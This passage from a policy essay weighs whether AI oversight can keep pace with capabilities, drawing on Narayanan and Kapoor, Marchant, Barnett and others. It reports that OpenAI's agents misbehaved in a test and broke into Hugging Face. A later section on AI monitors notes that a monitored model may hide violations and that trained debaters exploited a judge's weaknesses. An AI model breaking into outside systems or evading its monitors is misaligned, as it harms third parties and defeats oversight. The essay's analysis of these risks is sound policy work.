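| 14-day wait before a new model helps develop later ones | Anthropic | In force |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | At work, with less access than an employee |
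| Shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Followed by GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | All frontier developers | Proposed |

All the measures in force are voluntary, and most apply to one company. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is therefore a real sacrifice, which is also why Anthropic may find it hard to continue if nobody joins it.

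People who think oversight is failing can cite the dates of the incidents, and those who think it is working can cite the pauses, but the two kinds of evidence concern different timescales. A company that takes nine days to trace an attack can't stop one that is over in three, but it can still change how it trains its next model, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. The pauses would be enough if early incidents always did little harm and gave developers time to learn from them. If Amodei is right about what a more capable group of agents could do, the first serious attack might not give them that time.

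OpenAI's pauses also followed events that had become public or were about to, so they don't show what a company would do about a danger known only to its own staff. The shelved release is better evidence, because the problem appeared in internal tests. Anthropic's current delay will provide more evidence. If the company starts training in January, its embedded evaluators should be able to tell the public whether security and alignment had improved enough to justify starting, provided Anthropic lets them publish the evidence.

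## Reasons to think the lag can be managed, and the replies

Few sceptics claim that oversight keeps pace with AI. The best-known sceptical essay is probably *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They accept that regulation lags behind technology (the pacing problem), and say the lag is a problem "even without any future acceleration" in how fast people adopt AI.

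Anyone who says there is no lag has to show that tests and rules arrive at about the same time as the capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the five years the EU needed before it could enforce its rules for frontier models. It is easier to argue that the lag is tolerable, because this requires only that little serious and lasting harm happens before the safeguards arrive. Some sceptics add that people can shorten the lag.

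### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and *diffusion*, the spread of those products into ordinary use. A better model can appear suddenly, but they expect diffusion to take decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about 40 years after Edison's first central power station, once owners had rearranged whole factories around production lines.

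They think AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes do serious harm. They collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. A sepsis-detection tool from Epic, an American hospital software company, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could partly rely on doctors who had already spotted the sepsis.

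A law that lags behind an AI capability can still be in time if the capability is adopted slowly. Suppose a model could manage a hospital's drug orders in 2026, but hospitals first let one do so in 2034. A law on such systems that took effect in 2031 would come five years after the capability but three years before anyone used it on patients.

The Census Bureau's survey of American firms, which asks every two weeks whether they have recently used AI, gives this argument some support. In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question from producing goods or services to any business function, as the Federal Reserve (2026) explains, so older figures aren't comparable. On the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the Census data by the consultancy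 Kent Applied. At that rate the share would take about 21 months to double, compared with about four months for the time horizon.

AI use is higher among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated from the same data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighting firms by number of employees.

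Firms that report using AI may use it very little. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, far above the Census figure, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. In *Data-centre slowdown*, a Mint columnist contrasts OpenAI's hundreds of mathematics manuscripts with a bank whose chatbot still can't sort out a funds transfer.

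Narayanan thinks unreliable models are one cause. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he described tests of models that three companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might do the same 70% of jobs correctly every time, and a company could safely give it those jobs. Or it might fail unpredictably at any job 30% of the time. If this second agent did one job every working day, it would get through a 20-day month without a failure less than once in a thousand months.

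But slow adoption is not always careful. Goldman Sachs surveyed small businesses that had been through its training programme, and about 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). These businesses don't represent all small firms, but they show that a company can adopt AI before writing rules for its use.

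A more serious objection is that a single user can cause some harms. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), where they answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They reply that their argument about slow diffusion was only ever about the labour market. An attacker doesn't have to retrain staff or reorganise a company, so Kapoor and Narayanan rely on better defences against deliberate misuse.

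Harm can also happen before a developer releases anything. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay that risks come mainly from using AI in the world, so the speed of progress in the laboratory matters little. They also argued that a system that behaved badly would fail in some unimportant setting, and people would shut it down before trusting it with anything serious. OpenAI's agents did misbehave in a test, which was supposed to be safe, but they still broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the damage was small and that OpenAI found the problem before giving those agents more important work. Even so, the attack is a clear exception to the claim that risk arises only after adoption.

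A good record of where serious incidents begin would help settle the disagreement. Slow adoption gives regulators useful time if most incidents come from companies that use AI carelessly, but the Census figures are the wrong thing to watch if most come from lone attackers or from developers' own tests. The best-documented cases of 2026 began at AI developers, but two developers disclosed most of them, so the record may be unrepresentative.

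### Law that follows technology

Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, objects to the common picture of law losing a race with technology. A new technology doesn't create a need for new law just by being new, because much existing law already covers what people do with it. Someone who uses a chatbot to swindle a pensioner has still committed fraud. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) she sorts the legal problems that new technology does cause into four kinds, all of which have examples in AI:

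- A new activity may need a rule of its own, as AI models that build their successors might.
- Nobody may know how an existing rule applies. Lawyers disagree, for instance, about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that is still in testing.
- A rule may cover too much or too little. A threshold based on training computation misses a model that becomes more capable by computing for longer when people use it.
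- A rule may lose its purpose, as a requirement for ink signatures did once electronic ones were good enough.

Only the first of these clearly calls for a new kind of law. Courts can often settle an uncertain rule, and a legislature can amend a badly drawn one.

The history of car safety shows how far existing law can go. Donald MacPherson was hurt when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and another company had made the wheel, but in 1916 New York's highest court held Buick responsible for failing to inspect it, without needing a new statute. But liability did much less to make cars safer in a crash. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of the car, people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. A federal appeals court held only in 1968, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to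 protect people in a crash.

Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959. Ralph Nader attacked the car industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965, and Congress intervened the next year. Federal rules required manufacturers to fit belts in new cars from 1968, and in 1984 New York became the first state to require people to wear them.

| Year | US road deaths per 100 million miles driven |
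|---|---|
| 1921 | About 24 |
| 1966 | About 5.5 |
| 2019 | About 1.1 |

The death rate fell by about three-quarters in the 45 years before the federal law and by about four-fifths in the 53 years after it. Roads, medical care and driving habits also improved, so the law doesn't account for all of the later fall. A country can apparently make a dangerous technology much safer even if its legislature acts decades late. But more than a million Americans had died on the roads by 1966, and an earlier law would probably have saved many of them.

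Laws can also come too early. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, and proposed that manufacturers build in government access to private communications. Court rulings and executive branch decisions eventually undid most of this, and encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan use the case to warn against restricting a technology because of harms people only anticipate.

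*How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier 2026) gives a more recent example. Legislators in Utah and Washington want AI companion apps to remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to a machine. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, says nobody knows whether this works, and that people may learn to ignore these reminders along with more important ones. He wants such laws to expire unless legislators renew them, and to fund the collection of evidence about their effects.

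Each car crash killed a few people and added a little to what everyone knew, and no crash made it harder for Congress to pass a law later. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett argues that AI, by contrast, could leave governments unable to restrain its development if they later came to believe it was too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

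His answer depends on the computer chips. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which today are mostly in a fairly small number of large data centres that inspectors could find. But researchers keep discovering ways to reach the same capability with less computation, and published estimates of the saving range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If these savings continue, a single chip would eventually be enough, and inspectors could not find every chip. For a model that needs 10,000 chips today, this would take a little over eight years at 3-fold a year, or about two years and three months at 60-fold, assuming training takes equally long in each case.

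A model that already exists is even harder to control, because it needs only a few chips to run. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Even a government that had deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival that no copies remained. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He considers four of them reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible. These are one researcher's judgements, but his main point doesn't depend on the exact count.

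Barnett's argument for keeping the option open depends on how likely catastrophically dangerous models are. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from a model that pursues the wrong goals a *speculative* risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the risk is above zero, though we might find out through research. Barnett could accept that description and still want to keep the option open until the research is done. The encryption case also helps him in one respect, because the government could lift its restrictions once they looked mistaken, but nobody can recall a model's weights after publication.

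A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case for waiting doesn't apply to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

Measuring how fast the computation needed for a fixed level of capability is falling, and what share of the world's AI chips governments could locate, would show how risky it is to wait. If the computation falls slowly and most chips stay in large data centres, legislators can take their time. If a small company could soon train models that only the largest companies can train now, a law that arrives as late as the car-safety law did might be too late to control anything.

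### Rules without a legislature

Gary Marchant, who described the pacing problem in 2011, has since argued that governments needn't wait for legislation. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), he recommends *soft law*, which covers guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and other measures that courts can't directly enforce. He had taken part in discussions 15 years earlier in which some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but the United States still had no law specifically about it in 2021.

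Soft law can have force if somebody else enforces it. Leading journals won't publish stem cell research unless the scientists followed agreed standards, so scientists follow them. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that ignores a guideline, and a court can use an established guideline as the measure of reasonable care when deciding who pays for an accident.

Agencies can also use their existing powers to write binding rules themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration did this for small drones in 2016. Narayanan and Kapoor say that its rules settled doubts about liability, and that the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose quickly. Regulation helped the technology spread in this case, so writing rules sooner doesn't always slow progress.

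Enforcement is the weak point, and the best evidence comes from Marchant's own research. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for enforcing their commitments. He also warns that guidelines work best when following them helps a company, and that following AI guidelines will often reduce profits.

Suppose a safety test costs a developer $10 million, and passing it lowers the company's insurance bill by $12 million. The developer will run the test even if no law requires it. But if the test also delays a release and costs $200 million in sales, the discount is far too small to make up for the loss, and the developer has a reason to skip the test or choose an easier one. Soft law is therefore likely to fail when safety requires a company to delay or cancel a valuable model.

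The White House accord, which has no penalties, will be a good test of soft law. If a company delays a profitable release because the accord's auditors report a problem, that will be much stronger evidence that soft law can restrain companies than a published code and a list of signatures.

### AI assistants for overseers

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Frazier also propose a way to shorten the lag. They argue that AI systems will soon be able to do much of the work of complying with regulations, such as reading the rules, checking records and drafting reports, so compliance would get cheaper as AI improved. They suggest that legislators could pass a law now that takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work it requires.

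This would make it easier to avoid acting too early or too late. Companies wouldn't have to pay for expensive compliance before the tools existed, and small firms wouldn't need a large legal department. The legislature would also finish its slow work in advance. Faster progress in AI would bring the law into force sooner, the reverse of the usual pacing problem.

However, somebody would have to decide when the tools were good enough, and companies that wanted to delay the law would have reason to argue that the tools weren't ready. The ability to automate compliance may also arrive after the danger the law is meant to address. And a company can comply cheaply without being safe. An AI assistant could write an excellent incident report, but only about an incident the company had noticed. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack, and better paperwork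 wouldn't have helped it find out sooner.

People also have to check the assistants. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten break a safety rule. An AI monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless actions. That produces about 1,009 alarms a day. If each takes a person five minutes to check, the total is about 84 hours of work, a full day for more than ten people. The monitor makes an otherwise impossible job feasible, but people are still needed, and one violation a day still gets through. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, the missed violation may well be the kind that model is best at hiding.

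Narayanan is happy for AI to do the mundane parts of refereeing scientific papers, so that people have more time for judgement. But he calls full automation "a trap", because scientists would be handing AI systems control over the direction of research. The same reasoning applies to regulation. Regulators remain in charge if they use AI to look for missing entries in a safety report, but they give up control if they let it decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

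Regulators could test how far to trust an AI assistant by planting violations in the records it reads and counting how many it misses. Some of the violations should come from models rewarded for evading the assistant, since AI debaters trained to persuade an AI judge learned to exploit its weaknesses. If the assistant kept catching such violations as models improved, the argument that AI can help oversight keep up would be much stronger.

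### Resilience

People can prepare to withstand dangers they can't predict. Narayanan and Kapoor call this *resilience* and make it their main policy proposal. It includes early-warning systems, better defences, and legal protection for employees who report problems. Most of these measures help whether or not the harm comes from AI, so people can start on them without first agreeing about AI's future.

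Their example of misuse is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving away a password. When a user asks a model for a persuasive email, the request can look the same whether the email is meant to sell shoes or steal passwords. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the attack later, whoever wrote the message. In biology, they propose that suppliers screen orders for synthetic biological material and track who obtains dangerous materials, because an attacker needs supplies and practical skill as well as instructions.

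People who think the lag can be managed mainly cite the history of computer security. Programs that search automatically for security flaws have for years been far better at finding them than unaided people, and anyone can download these programs. Society survived them without a ban, and defenders came to use them heavily, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

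But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the earlier transition was rough. When the internet was young, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and attackers briefly upset the balance completely. The two think AI could upset it again, and name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended.

Some organisations can build defences faster than others, so early access to a model will not protect them all equally. Suppose a developer gives a powerful new model to defenders three months before an equally capable model becomes available to everyone. A bank that can fix its flaws in one month will have two months to spare, but a hospital that needs nine months to replace an old machine will be exposed for six. Restricting the model for longer would protect the hospital, but Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can gain a few months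 at most, because openly published models follow the best private ones so closely. They do accept that testing before release could give defenders useful time, so here resilience and restriction work better together than either does alone.

Resilience also depends on the slow institutions it is supposed to make less important, because governments have to pass laws, find money and get many agencies to work together. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American record so far "underwhelming". They expect governments that don't invest in resilience to be forced into harsher and less effective restrictions later. So anyone who cites resilience as a reason not to worry about slow government has to explain how that government will build it in time.

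Progress in resilience is fairly easy to measure. A health ministry could record how long its hospitals take to install an urgent security fix and compare this with how soon attackers start to exploit the flaw. Investigators could place harmless test orders with suppliers of synthetic DNA and count how many get through screening. If those numbers improve faster than attackers' tools do, resilience is making up for poor foresight.

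### Self-interest and half measures

Some people distrust the warnings because of their source. Frazier admires Amodei's thinking but advises policymakers to treat it with healthy scepticism, because Amodei has "significant skin in the game". Frazier also warns that costly rules favour established companies. Amodei points out that California's and New York's laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but startups dispute that the exemption frees them from the burden.

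A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim, and outsiders have checked some of these claims. The British government's tests of Astra and METR's review of Anthropic's data don't rely on a chief executive's word. Amodei's forecast of what rogue agents could soon do, however, rests on his own judgement. Companies that tell legislators to wait have interests too. The charge of commercial motive doesn't apply to people like Barnett, who has no model to sell, although his institute has a long-held position to defend.

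Barnett's reasoning also supports the opposite objection, that slowing AI down is far too little. Suppose the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants doubled the time AI takes to improve. A capability measure that would have grown 512-fold in three years would then take six. The extra three years help only if people finish the safeguards in that time, and the dangerous models still exist at the end. Barnett wants governments to agree not to train such models at all. The agreement he describes would ban training above a fixed amount of computation, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that weakens the limit, and let countries inspect one another.

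Kapoor and Narayanan think such controls would fail. Nuclear nonproliferation worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and they see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI. Barnett thinks there is one, since a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Both could be right about different periods. Chips limit who can train the largest models today, but they will limit fewer people as training gets more efficient.

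The two sides disagree more about a ban than about the first steps. Barnett says that a government needs much the same equipment and inspectors to slow AI development as to stop it, and that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding chips already sold. Someone who only wants to slow development could therefore support a register of new chips for the same practical reason as someone who wants to stop it. Kapoor and Narayanan would want to know the limits of the government's powers. They ask anyone who proposes controls to say in advance whether those controls would also restrict openly published models or require approval for every release.
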